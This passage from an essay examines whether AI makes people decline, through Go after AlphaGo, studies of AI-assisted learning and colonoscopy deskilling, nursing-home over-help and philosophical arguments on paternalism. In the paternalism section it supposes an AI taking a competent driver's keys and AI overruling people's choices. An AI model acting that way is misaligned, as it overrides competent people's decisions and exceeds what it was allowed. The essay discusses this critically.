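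The blogger's other objection is that the improvement stops where the game becomes difficult. Shin, Kim and Kim found a clear gain in the first fifty moves and none between moves 51 and 140. In Choi and colleagues' results, the younger players' extra gain shrinks from 0.21 points over the first 30 moves to 0.05 over the first 180, roughly what one would expect if they had gained little after the opening. According to tuesdaybornwhale, games are mostly decided after move 60, so experts may have copied openings they do not understand well enough to exploit.

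This is a good objection to the tests, and it makes the improvement look narrower than the headline figures suggest. But professionals memorised corner patterns before 2016 too, and the ones they know now are better. Even if the objection is right, human players improved in one part of the game and stayed level in the middle game. Machines quickly overtook them, so the players have declined in relative terms, but no absolute decline has been measured.

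### Fewer openings and wider access

Later research has complicated the early findings. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight moves exchanged in a corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Patterns that had dominated for years quickly went out of use. The most popular new pattern had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The new patterns also left the two players with more nearly equal chances.

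However, play became less varied. The four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of play in the years before the programs, and their share rose to as much as 37%. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to a fall from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

This is compatible with the finding that play became more original, because the two papers measured different things. Shin and colleagues measured how early in a game the whole board differed from every earlier game, and players can combine familiar corner patterns in many new ways. Professionals also had to abandon the old patterns before they could converge on new ones, so they could play differently from their predecessors and still play much like one another.

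By 2026, professionals normally practised with KataGo every day. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as the program more than 37% of the time. This is weak evidence that he imitates it, because roughly 40% of the opening moves in the records since 1950 also match KataGo's first choice, and most of those players had never seen a superhuman program. The two figures may not cover the same parts of the game, but strong players evidently agree with the program fairly often without copying it.

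The programs have also made good teaching more accessible. The best players used to learn by studying with one another, and women had little access to the leading men's training groups. Digital Watch reports that several women have now reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time. The benefits are still uneven. Choi, Kang and colleagues found that the top tenth of professionals adopted the new patterns more than the bottom tenth, perhaps because a program shows that a move is good but not why, and it takes a strong player to work out the reason.

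Professionals used to replay a finished game together and discuss where it had gone wrong. In an interview that Choi, Kim and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said that Go programs have made that discussion "almost meaningless" but have given him limitless help in developing his skill. A measure of move quality captures only the improvement in skill.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee retired three years after the match, as Blue Roof Politics notes in *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. According to the headline of a 2019 Yonhap news agency interview, listed in Gwern's *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, he retired because he could not win against AI players. In a later book, Lee asks what a professional is for in a game that has "a predetermined answer". He has also said that Go used to be an art and that imitation has spoiled it.

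These reasons reflect a lost belief about how good he was, rather than a loss of ability. No machine had taken his place in any tournament. In Korea, the traditional name for the highest professional rank, ninth dan, means someone who has entered the realm of the gods. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* explains that players took the title to mean they could hold their own against a god of Go, if one existed. AlphaGo showed that they were much further from perfect play than they had supposed.

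Being overtaken by a machine therefore does sometimes lead to the regret and status anxiety Sparrow describes, but probably mostly in people at the very top. A professional ranked 280th already knew of 279 better players, and AlphaGo added one more, whereas Lee had hardly ever had to think of himself as second-rate.

Other top players have reacted differently. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The American teacher Nate Morse discusses the match in *Go lives*, an interview with Lantz. FineArt, another strong program, wins about nine in ten games against professionals who are given the same head start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. In the second game he played a notoriously complicated corner sequence without a mistake because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. Morse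 thinks that KataGo was playing less aggressively than it could have, so the result may overstate Shin's strength. Two wealthy fans paid for the match and hope to hold one every year.

### The hobbyists who rebuilt video games

Another group of experts, hobbyists who decompile old video games, fared worse in the same year. *Decompilation* means working backwards from a finished program to source code that a person can read and change. The hobbyists do this partly to improve the games, for example by adding a widescreen picture. Decompilation used to be "brutally difficult", according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), but AI now does it easily.

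The website decomp.dev had tracked these projects since 2024. Its progress bars were meant to keep contributors motivated, as Rétrologie explains in *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. On 15 October 2026 its operator, Luke Street, announced that it would close. He complained of low-effort AI contributions and of people copying existing projects, according to Adam (2026) in *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*. Some groups of hobbyists have given up, McClure reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026).

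Street blamed certain uses of AI for breaking the community, but did not say that the hobby had become pointless. Some people will no doubt go on decompiling games by hand even though the index has closed. The hobbyists lost much of the shared practice in which they had used their ability, but there is no reason to think that they had become any worse at decompiling.

### When an outstripped practice survives

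The Go and decompilation communities wanted different things from their activities. Once somebody has rebuilt a game's code, by whatever means, there is little need to rebuild it again. A game of Go leaves no such product for a machine to supply with less effort. The players want to play, and the spectators want to see people make mistakes and recover from them. Some hobbyists surely enjoyed decompiling for its own sake, but they had organised themselves around getting games decompiled, and AI could do that faster.

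Go players also compete with one another, so a stronger program does not devalue the prize as long as it stays out of the tournament. Somebody has to make and enforce rules that keep programs out. A project that accepts contributions from strangers has no such protection, and online Go has often had too little. The Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez estimates in *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026) that about half the students at one online school used AI in at least one practice game, although the games carried no prizes or ratings. Most were curious or lazy rather than ambitious. They would get stuck, glance at the program on a second screen, and still feel that the game was their own. In important online tournaments, making players sit in front of a camera stopped nearly all cheating, even though a determined cheat could easily have got round it.

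Learning from the machine is a different kind of condition. The Korean conscripts could not study with the programs, and their play stayed about as good as before. Evidently, people can keep up a practice without a superhuman teacher if they still value it and have each other to play against, but they need the teacher to improve. Lee's case also shows that a practice can survive even if some people give it up. He had opponents and could have studied with the programs, but he no longer saw the point.

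Go is a favourable case, but most paid work is more like decompilation. A client who orders a translation wants the text and does not much care whether a person enjoyed producing it. Choi, Kim and colleagues draw a related distinction between AI that instructs people and AI that assists them. They compare the second to a calculator, which speeds up a sum but may weaken the user's arithmetic. Tournament rules force Go players to choose their moves without the program, but offices have no such rule and employers have little reason to introduce one.

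## AI users and nursing-home residents who lost ability through too much help

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo, but people who let AI do their work or homework may lose ability. If they do, human decline would be absolute as well as relative, and AI's help would be making humanity more like the frail parent.

Nursing-home residents were losing abilities through too much help long before AI users were. One resident can't button her shirt because she has had a stroke, and another can't because an aide has buttoned it for her every morning for two years. A visitor would see no difference between them, but the second resident didn't need the help when it began.

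### Ten minutes of fractions

The best causal evidence on AI comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments on a total of 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans worked through fifteen fraction problems. About half had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on right answers and anyone could skip a problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

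On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and the control group solved 73%. The AI users skipped 20%, compared with 11% for the control group.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. To exclude people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 41 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191. The remaining controls were therefore probably better at fractions from the start than the remaining AI users.

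In the second experiment, all 667 participants did three easy problems before any of them had AI, and the researchers excluded people who solved none. The controls got a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, which was removed when the AI users lost the AI, in case losing help itself put people off. This time the two groups lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%. The AI users solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%. The gap had shrunk from sixteen points to six, so the flaw probably explains a good part of the first result. The AI users still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

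The third experiment gave 201 participants reading questions from practice papers for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Those who had used the AI later solved 76% of the questions on their own and skipped 8%, while the controls solved 89% and skipped 1%. The effect on unaided performance appeared in all three experiments. The effect on persistence is clear in the reading experiment but doubtful in the better of the two fraction experiments.

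### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | not reported here |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The participants chose how to use the AI, so the results don't show that answers do the harm and hints are safe. People who want to finish quickly will both copy answers and skip problems. The people who ignored the AI did twelve points better than the controls, who had no AI. Ignoring it can hardly have taught them anything about fractions, so they were presumably more able or more motivated than the average control. Those who took hints may have differed in the same way from those who took answers.

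Liu and colleagues reply that the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. This is some evidence that the groups were similar in skill, but little evidence that they were similar in persistence, because hardly anybody skips an easy problem. In every one of these groups where the initial skip rate can be calculated from the reported changes, people had skipped only 1 or 2% of the easy problems.

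These experiments also don't show that anyone lost an ability, since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The controls had just practised on a dozen problems and saw the correct solution whenever they went wrong. People who copied answers missed most of that practice, which may explain their lower scores. Some may also have been annoyed at losing the AI halfway through a task that paid the same whatever they did. Liu and colleagues tested people once, straight away, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted even for the rest of the day. Their worry about months and years of use depends on such effects adding up.

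### Programmers who did not learn

Practice matters most to people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a library for the programming language Python that none of them knew. They randomly gave some of the engineers an AI assistant that could write the code for them. All then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary that Anthropic, an AI company, published as its own research, those who had used AI averaged 50% and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong. The AI users finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

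The researchers watched recordings of the engineers' screens and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Those who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who asked the AI only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, practically the same as engineers working without AI. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. The groups had between two and seven members each, and nobody assigned people to them, so, as with the comparison of answers with hints, the differences may reflect who chose each method rather than the method itself. The quiz also came only minutes after the task, and an engineer who scored badly might still have learned Trio well over the following month.

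Even at face value, this is a failure to gain an ability rather than a loss of one, since no engineer knew less about Trio at the end than at the beginning. Yet if the same thing happened to every new recruit, the profession would decline in absolute terms without any individual getting worse. The older engineers who could debug would retire, and the younger ones would never have learned. In Seattle, by contrast, most abilities rose from one generation to the next.

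### Endoscopists before and after AI

To find a loss of skill, researchers have to study people who already had it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

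The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The margin of error on this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, did not drop, although these are rare enough that a modest drop might not show.

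Other things besides AI use changed between the two periods, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Doctors with that many patients may hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

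Detection also fell on days when the tool was on, from 28.4% before the tool was introduced to 25.3%, which gives a further reason for doubt. Earlier randomised trials suggest that such tools raise detection by about eight points. This second fall could be chance, but it is hard to explain by deskilling alone, because the doctors would have had to lose so much skill in three months that the AI could not make up for it. Something about the patients or the workload may also have changed.

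*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven beginners found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first period and the last.

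Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored the Polish study, suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have paid less attention on the days without it. If so, the effect came from a habit of relying on AI, which fades once the AI is gone. But the Norwegian figures are too imprecise to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The beginners had also gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which should have improved their performance and could have masked a small loss.

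A recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to AI. Lasting decline among experts who use AI is therefore possible but unproven. There is better evidence that AI can stop people from practising, and so from learning.

### Houseplants on the fourth floor

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. If so, some of their decline came from the home rather than from age, and might be reversible. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their experiment on two floors of a home in Connecticut. On the fourth floor, the administrator gave a talk stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves, let them make choices,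 and gave them plants to look after. On the second floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility, and nurses watered the plants. Questionnaires and observations afterwards found that the fourth-floor residents were happier, more alert and more active.

The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. The two floors held 91 residents, but the main ratings cover only 45, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. Langer and Rodin chose the two floors because their residents were similar, and decided at random which floor would get which talk. But each talk went to only one floor, so a kinder nurse or a sunnier corridor could have produced the whole effect. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, adds that fitter people may live higher up because they can manage the stairs.

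Langer and Rodin returned eighteen months later and reported that the benefits had lasted. Most strikingly, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30%). A year after publication, they corrected an error in the calculation. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, and they called for "a more cautious interpretation" (quoted in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*). The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 8%.

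Hall goes further and concludes that there was no effect on mortality, but an experiment with twenty deaths is too small to show that. Halving the death rate would matter a great deal if the effect were real. For the same reason, it is wrong to cite the plants as proof that responsibility prolongs life.

Richard Schulz ran a related experiment at about the same time, with 40 residents of a retirement home. For two months, college students visited three groups of residents. One group decided when the student would come and for how long, the second had no say but knew the times in advance, and the third got visits without notice. A fourth group got no visits. The first two groups did better than the other two, but the residents who chose the times did no better than those who only knew them in advance.

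When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents up over the few years after the study ended and the students left, the two groups that had benefited had declined steeply, while the others had stayed much the same. With about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could explain much of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a period of choice may do harm, depending on what follows it. Schulz's residents had control over something that other people provided and could withdraw, whereas Langer and Rodin's residents were told that they were responsible for their own lives, and could go on believing it after the researchers had left.

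### What staff respond to

The psychologist Margret Baltes looked directly at how ordinary care might make people less able, which neither experiment shows. From the late 1970s, she and her colleagues observed how residents and staff in American and German nursing homes responded to each other. When a resident needed or accepted help with washing, dressing or eating, staff usually responded at once and offered company and conversation along with the help. They mostly ignored residents who managed alone. Baltes called these patterns the dependence-support script and the independence-ignore script.

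Baltes thought that residents accepted help partly to get company. Many were lonely, and letting an aide put on their socks reliably got them ten minutes of someone's time. A resident who insisted on doing it herself would get less attention. Observation alone can't rule out the alternative explanation, that staff help the people who can't cope. But when Baltes and her colleagues trained staff to encourage self-care, residents did more for themselves, so at least some of them had been able to all along.

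The staff helped too much for practical reasons, not because they were lazy or unkind. Dressing a resident is quicker than waiting while they dress, and relatives who see an old man struggle with his buttons may complain. An AI assistant creates similar incentives, even for users who aren't lonely. It answers as soon as they ask and does nothing while they work alone, so it immediately rewards asking but not persevering. A deadline gives them another reason to ask.

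### How help can create the need for help

The AI studies and the nursing-home studies suggest the same mechanism. Suppose a man needs an ability of 60 to manage his mornings and has 70, so he can manage, but slowly.

1. Somebody helps him anyway, because it is quicker or kinder.
2. He no longer does the task himself, so he gets less practice.
3. His ability falls to 55. Or it stays at 70, but he comes to doubt it and stops trying.
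4. He now fails or gives up when he is alone, so he gets more help, and practises even less.

He didn't need help at the first step, but by the fourth he falls short by 5, and anyone who assesses him then will find that he needs the help. Over-help is therefore hard for the people involved to detect. The same is true of a junior programmer who has never debugged anything alone and whose manager correctly concludes that she can't do without the AI.

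How quickly people recover depends largely on whether they have lost ability or confidence. Langer and Rodin's residents seem to have become more alert within weeks, too soon to have relearned much, so they had probably lost confidence or interest. People in that position can recover quickly once they have something to do. Someone whose muscles have wasted, or who never learned the skill, needs months or years.

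Liu and colleagues propose two ways AI might drive the last step. First, each time a machine finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take a little less time, so working unaided feels harder than it used to. Second, people who rarely work unaided don't find out what they are capable of, so they give up on things they could have done. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not measure expectations or self-knowledge, and no study has followed people through every step of the circle. The German study of literacy and numeracy only weakly supports the idea that lack of practice lowers ability.

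### Care that builds ability

Stuart Russell fears that this circle could affect a whole civilisation, which he calls "human enfeeblement". His remedy is cultural. People would have to value autonomy and ability for their own sake, because no technical safeguard can make them practise. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025), who co-authored the experiments on fractions, considers what the carer ought to do, using examples from science fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", a machine provides everyone with food, housing and medical care, and people can no longer live without it or look after one another. In a story by Ray Bradbury, a father removes a machine that paints pictures because he wants his son to learn to paint. The boy replies that he doesn't want to do anything except look, listen and smell.

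Christian thinks real care has to make people able to care for one another and, eventually, to do without the carer. Raising a child clearly has this aim. Christian admits that care late in life can't have it in the same form, since a dying woman won't become independent, but he thinks such care keeps some of the same spirit because the carer still prepares her for an experience of her own.

This exception matters for the comparison with an ageing parent, because a designer who copied the care of the very old would copy the one kind of care that has largely given up on independence. There is no reason to give up on it for people who have not declined. A healthy adult needs a helper who leaves her as independent as she was. Christian's model of the child does not fit her either, because she has no childhood dependence to outgrow.

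Rousse applies the same reasoning to the capacity to care about things, which he thinks consists of skills that people keep only by using them. One such skill is putting an unease into words. Women who had put up with mistreatment at work could organise against it more easily once somebody had coined the phrase "sexual harassment". If an AI drafts people's complaints and opinions for them, instead of helping them find their own words as a carer would, they may never work out what they think. Rousse calls this *catering*, by which he means giving people what they want so smoothly that they have no occasion to practise.

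But AI could also lead people to care more. A man who writes badly might complain to his landlord for the first time because an AI helped him draft the letter, and the reply might lead him to join a tenants' group. Rousse judges a system by whether it supports or replaces the user's effort to say what matters. The letter would probably pass that test if the man told the AI what was wrong, but fail if he only pressed a button.

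### Skills that people no longer need

Perhaps much of this loss is nothing to regret. Most people today can't shoe a horse or work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone thinks less of them for it. Each forgotten skill is an absolute decline, but if daily life no longer requires it, nobody falls short of what they need to do, and people can spend the practice time on something else. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in its summary of the programming study, where it expects remembering the exact wording of commands to matter less as AI writes more code.

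Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that people don't need to do fractions because calculators can. They answer that a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra. That is a good answer for children, but not for a fifty-year-old accountant who learned algebra long ago. A better answer for adults is that they need some skills to check the machine. The engineers who had used AI were weakest at debugging, which somebody has to do when the AI's code fails. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma unaided can't tell when the software has missed one. This need may shrink if machines become reliable enough, but people who have lost the skill will find it hard to judge how reliable the machines are.

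Persistence is useful for nearly every skill, including those people take up for pleasure, whereas fractions are only one skill among thousands. A general loss of it would be serious even if machines did all the necessary work. Unfortunately, the evidence on persistence is thin. It consists of a few minutes of skipped problems, and the most careful comparison of fractions gave an unclear result.

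### Help for someone who has not declined

Under the norm of helping no more than needed, a frail parent should get just enough help to make up for what they can't do themselves. But if a father is healthy enough to get to the station on his own, the norm would seem to forbid his daughter to drive him there. That would be absurd, since people constantly accept help they could do without, because it saves time or because they like the company.

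So when someone has not declined, how much help they get has to depend on their wishes rather than their need. The norm can still serve a different purpose, which is to keep helpers from turning help that people want into help they can't do without, unless those people know this is happening and accept it. This leaves open whether anyone has really accepted such dependence on AI. The father who takes lifts to the station should at least find out, before a day when his daughter is away, that he can no longer walk there.

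The acceptable ways of preserving ability also differ between the two cases. An aide who waits while an old man does up his own buttons is helping him recover an ability. A solicitor who asks an AI to summarise a contract and gets a hint instead has good reason to be irritated. Liu and colleagues want AI systems to withhold help at times, as good mentors do, and they consider optional study modes a superficial fix because users will always be tempted to take the answer. They may be right about the temptation, but a capable adult is entitled to take the answer, and withholding it for her own good means deciding for her which skills she should keep. The case for withholding answers is much stronger with students, who have enrolled to learn, and with people who have asked for practice.

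For everybody else, the helper's main duty is probably to make sure people can see how well they do without help. In Poland, doctors and researchers could see that detection had fallen only because the software was off on some days. If it had been on every day, the clinics would have had no figures for how well the doctors did alone. Regular work without AI gives people this information and some of the practice they would otherwise miss.

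A profession's loss of a skill also lasts longer than an old person's. If a woman of ninety lets her daughter take over the cooking for good, she loses a skill that she would have used for a few more years. When a profession lets a skill go, future recruits will have nobody to learn it from. But not every doctor has to keep up every skill. A hospital can let most of its endoscopists rely on the software if enough of them still work without it to train the next ones and to notice when it misses something.

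## An intellectually enhanced majority and the rights of everyone else

A woman can keep all her abilities and still lose the right to use them if the people around her come to think she isn't able enough. The philosopher Daniel Wikler considers how this might happen to people of ordinary intelligence if a drug or genetic treatment made most others far cleverer. He asks whether the enhanced majority could restrict the minority's liberty for the minority's own good, as majorities already do with some people who have intellectual disabilities. He answers "In a word: yes" in an extract reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*.

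If he is right, people could lose their liberty because of relative decline, even if their own abilities stayed the same. For example, a devoted AI might take the car keys from a competent driver because the AI drove better.

### Wikler's argument

Wikler discussed the problem in a 1979 paper, *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded*, whose title uses the ordinary term of its day for people with mild intellectual disabilities. He returned to it in a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. Together they give roughly this argument:

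1. A society may sometimes stop adults with intellectual disabilities from doing things such as signing contracts or refusing medical treatment, for their own good.
2. The justification is that these adults can't make such decisions safely. It is not enough that other people are cleverer.
3. How much ability a person needs depends on how society works, and the majority arranges society to suit itself.
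4. People have no right to surroundings simple enough for them to manage.
5. A far cleverer majority would rearrange society to suit itself, and people of ordinary intelligence could no longer manage safely.
6. The majority could therefore restrict their liberty for their own good.

The first three steps come from the 1979 paper. In that paper, Wikler treated the fourth as a question of justice, since a simpler society would help the less able but leave everyone else somewhat worse off. By 2009 he was willing to draw the conclusion, and he also used it to test his readers' consistency. He asks whether people of ordinary intelligence who object to being wards object to guardianship itself, or only to being the ones under it.

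One response to Wikler's argument is to reject guardianship altogether. The United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities did so in 2014, when it told governments to replace guardianship with support and to stop making people's legal rights depend on tests of their mental capacity. Without guardianship, Wikler's argument would fail at its first step, but nobody would have the authority to stop a man with advanced dementia from giving his house to a stranger. Most countries have kept some form of guardianship for such cases.

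### The relative and threshold views of competence

On the relative view of competence, one person may overrule another if the gap between their abilities is large enough. Wikler saw in 1979 that this justifies too much. If a 30-point gap lets somebody with an IQ of 100 overrule somebody with an IQ of 70, it also lets somebody with an IQ of 130 overrule the person with an IQ of 100, which hardly anybody of average intelligence accepts. The relative view also makes a person's rights depend on who else is around. A widow who had run her farm for forty years would lose the right to run it when a much cleverer family moved in next door, and would get it back when they left.

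The threshold view of competence avoids both results. On this view, the right to decide depends only on whether human ability, H, is at least as great as the demand, D, that the decision makes. Ability above D adds nothing to that right. A racing driver is much better at driving than a district nurse, but both have passed the test and both may drive to work.

The abilities of others still matter, but only when someone needs a guardian. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the political philosopher Estlund (2019) suggests that interfering with someone for their own good is justified only if that person falls below some threshold of competence and whoever interferes is good enough to prevent serious mistakes. With human ability at 100, demand at 60 and machine ability, A, at 1,000, the machine easily meets the second condition, but it still may not interfere because the people are above the threshold.

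Schrag (1977) observes in *The Child in the Moral Order* that philosophers since Locke and Kant have mostly assumed that no differences among adults come close to the difference between adults and children. If so, a rule that compares people's abilities and a rule that sets a minimum will usually give the same answer about who may decide, so philosophers could long ignore the difference between the two views. The rules give different answers once there is something far more capable than any adult.

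### Thresholds that rise with the stakes

Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, sets a higher threshold for riskier decisions, so a person who wants a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg has to show more knowledge and better reasoning than a person who wants a haircut. This is sensible, but it could bring back the relative view. Suppose the treatment a doctor would choose saves 60 patients in 100 and the treatment an AI would choose saves 90. Before the AI existed, a patient who took the doctor's treatment was doing the best she could. Now she takes a serious risk by making the same choice, because a better treatment is available. Each improvement in the AI makes refusing its advice riskier, and so raises the standard she has to meet before anyone will respect her refusal.

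It would be hard to stop counting missed benefits as risks, since doctors already think it dangerous to refuse antibiotics. But Roberts's standard requires her to understand what is at stake, and that mostly doesn't get harder as the machine's ability grows and the stakes rise. Understanding that 90 is better than 60 takes no more intelligence than understanding that 60 is better than 30.

Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, would drop the threshold for competence. He thinks people deciding whether to respect a choice actually weigh several things: how much harm it would do, how much it matters by the chooser's own values, how badly overruling it would infringe their autonomy, and how well the chooser can decide. None of these involves comparing the chooser with someone cleverer, so his view doesn't support the relative one. But it protects people less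 than a threshold does, because a bad enough outcome could outweigh the wishes of a person with perfectly good judgement. If an AI could foresee many more bad outcomes than people can, it would find many more occasions to overrule them.

### From the farm to the city

Wikler's main contribution is to show that the threshold for competence can change while a person's ability stays the same. He notes that some people with mild intellectual disabilities don't seem slow to themselves or their neighbours on a farm, but do as soon as they move to a city. A man with an ability of 75 might need only 60 on the farm but 90 in the city, which other people have built to suit themselves, so the move would make him incompetent without any loss of ability.

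A more intelligent majority could do the same to everyone else, even if nobody moved. Leases might run to three hundred pages because most tenants could read them quickly, and banks might stop explaining their charges. If D rose to 150 while ordinary people stayed at 100, their relative decline would have become a functional shortfall, and on the threshold view they would no longer be competent to sign a lease. Like the woman in Wikler's example, they could lose the right to run their own lives, whereas Sparrow's woman with the outdated memory loses jobs and status to younger people.

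The tests that psychologists use to identify intellectual disability would make this worse. Publishers revise IQ tests from time to time so that the average stays at 100. Suppose nearly everyone gains 30 points and a few people gain nothing. After the next revision, the average person among those few would score about 70, which is roughly where psychologists start to consider a diagnosis. They also look for difficulties in daily life, which the three-hundred-page lease would cause.

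The people who fall behind in Wikler's story are a minority and can't vote to return the leases to a sensible length, whereas AI overtakes everyone at once, so the people it overtakes are still the whole electorate. Daily life may become more demanding anyway as banks and employers adopt AI, because nobody votes on the combined effect. The closest present counterpart to Wikler's minority is therefore people who can't or won't use AI in a society that increasingly assumes they do.

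### Liberal and egalitarian replies

In 2023 the philosopher Michael Gentzel answered Wikler on behalf of classical liberalism. Gentzel accepts that liberals let competent people restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good. But he denies that this allows enhanced people to restrict the liberty of people with normal abilities, because people with normal abilities are competent and liberalism protects everyone who is competent.

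This is a good answer to anyone who holds the relative view. It isn't enough against Wikler, who would say that they *were* competent until the demands rose. A liberal also has to explain why the line should stay where it is. Roberts's account of competence suggests an explanation. On this account, competence consists of the capacities to acquire knowledge, to work out how to get what one wants, and to form and revise a plan of life. A woman who wants to stay near her sister and keep a garden can still form that plan when leases become too hard for her to understand. She has only become worse at finding a lease that fits it. That is a reason for someone to read the lease for her, or for a court to strike out unfair terms, but hardly a reason for someone else to decide where she lives.

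Liberals can keep the threshold low in this way if they count only the ability to choose one's ends and some general sense about how to pursue them. But they can't remove the problem entirely. If a person couldn't foresee the consequences of nearly everything she tried, she would struggle to work out how to get anything she wanted, and one of Roberts's three capacities would be useless to her.

Another philosopher, Allen Buchanan, argues that moral status, or how much a being counts morally compared with others, has a threshold. In Buchanan's view, anyone who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it is a person, and reasoning better doesn't make anyone more of a person. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, contrasts this with wealth, which increases with every extra coin. On Buchanan's account, an enhanced genius would be a cleverer person with the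 same moral status as everyone else.

Agar objects that human equality is equally compatible with a weaker kind of threshold. A language school may put students with rather different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, yet still have an advanced class. Similarly, perhaps all human beings so far have had the same status because they differ so little, and a being of a much higher order would have a higher status. Agar adds that people may be unable to describe that higher status because they lack the mental capacity it consists of. He thinks they should give some weight to what sincere, much cleverer beings say about this, just as he accepts on mathematicians' authority that 0.999 recurring equals 1, though it still seems absurd to him.

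The school example shows that a higher status is possible, but the appeal to mathematicians is less convincing. A mathematician gains nothing if Agar accepts that the two numbers are equal, and other mathematicians would soon notice a mistake. Beings who declared themselves superior would gain a great deal, and people can sincerely believe conclusions that suit them. Agar thinks it would be wrong to create such beings, since their needs would come before everyone else's.

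Wikler's conclusion could still be true even if Buchanan is entirely right about moral status, because equal status rules out sacrificing the less able for the sake of the cleverer but doesn't rule out guardianship for their own good. A man whose brain injury has left him unable to handle money is as much a person as his sister, yet she may lawfully handle it for him.

### Adaptation before guardianship

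A better reply accepts nearly all of Wikler's argument but challenges the fourth step, where he denies that people have a right to surroundings they can manage. Perhaps nobody has a right to a society simple enough for them in every respect, but it doesn't follow that those who made society harder may put the people who now struggle with it under guardianship. Similarly, a council that replaces a ramp with steps can't use the steps to justify keeping a wheelchair user at home.

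Suppose that the majority has raised the demand from 60 to 150 and the minority still has an ability of 100. There are at least four things the majority could do about the missing 50:

- bring the demand back down for everybody
- add an easier route beside the hard one, such as a standard lease with no unusual terms
- provide someone to explain and advise, as courts provide interpreters
- appoint guardians.

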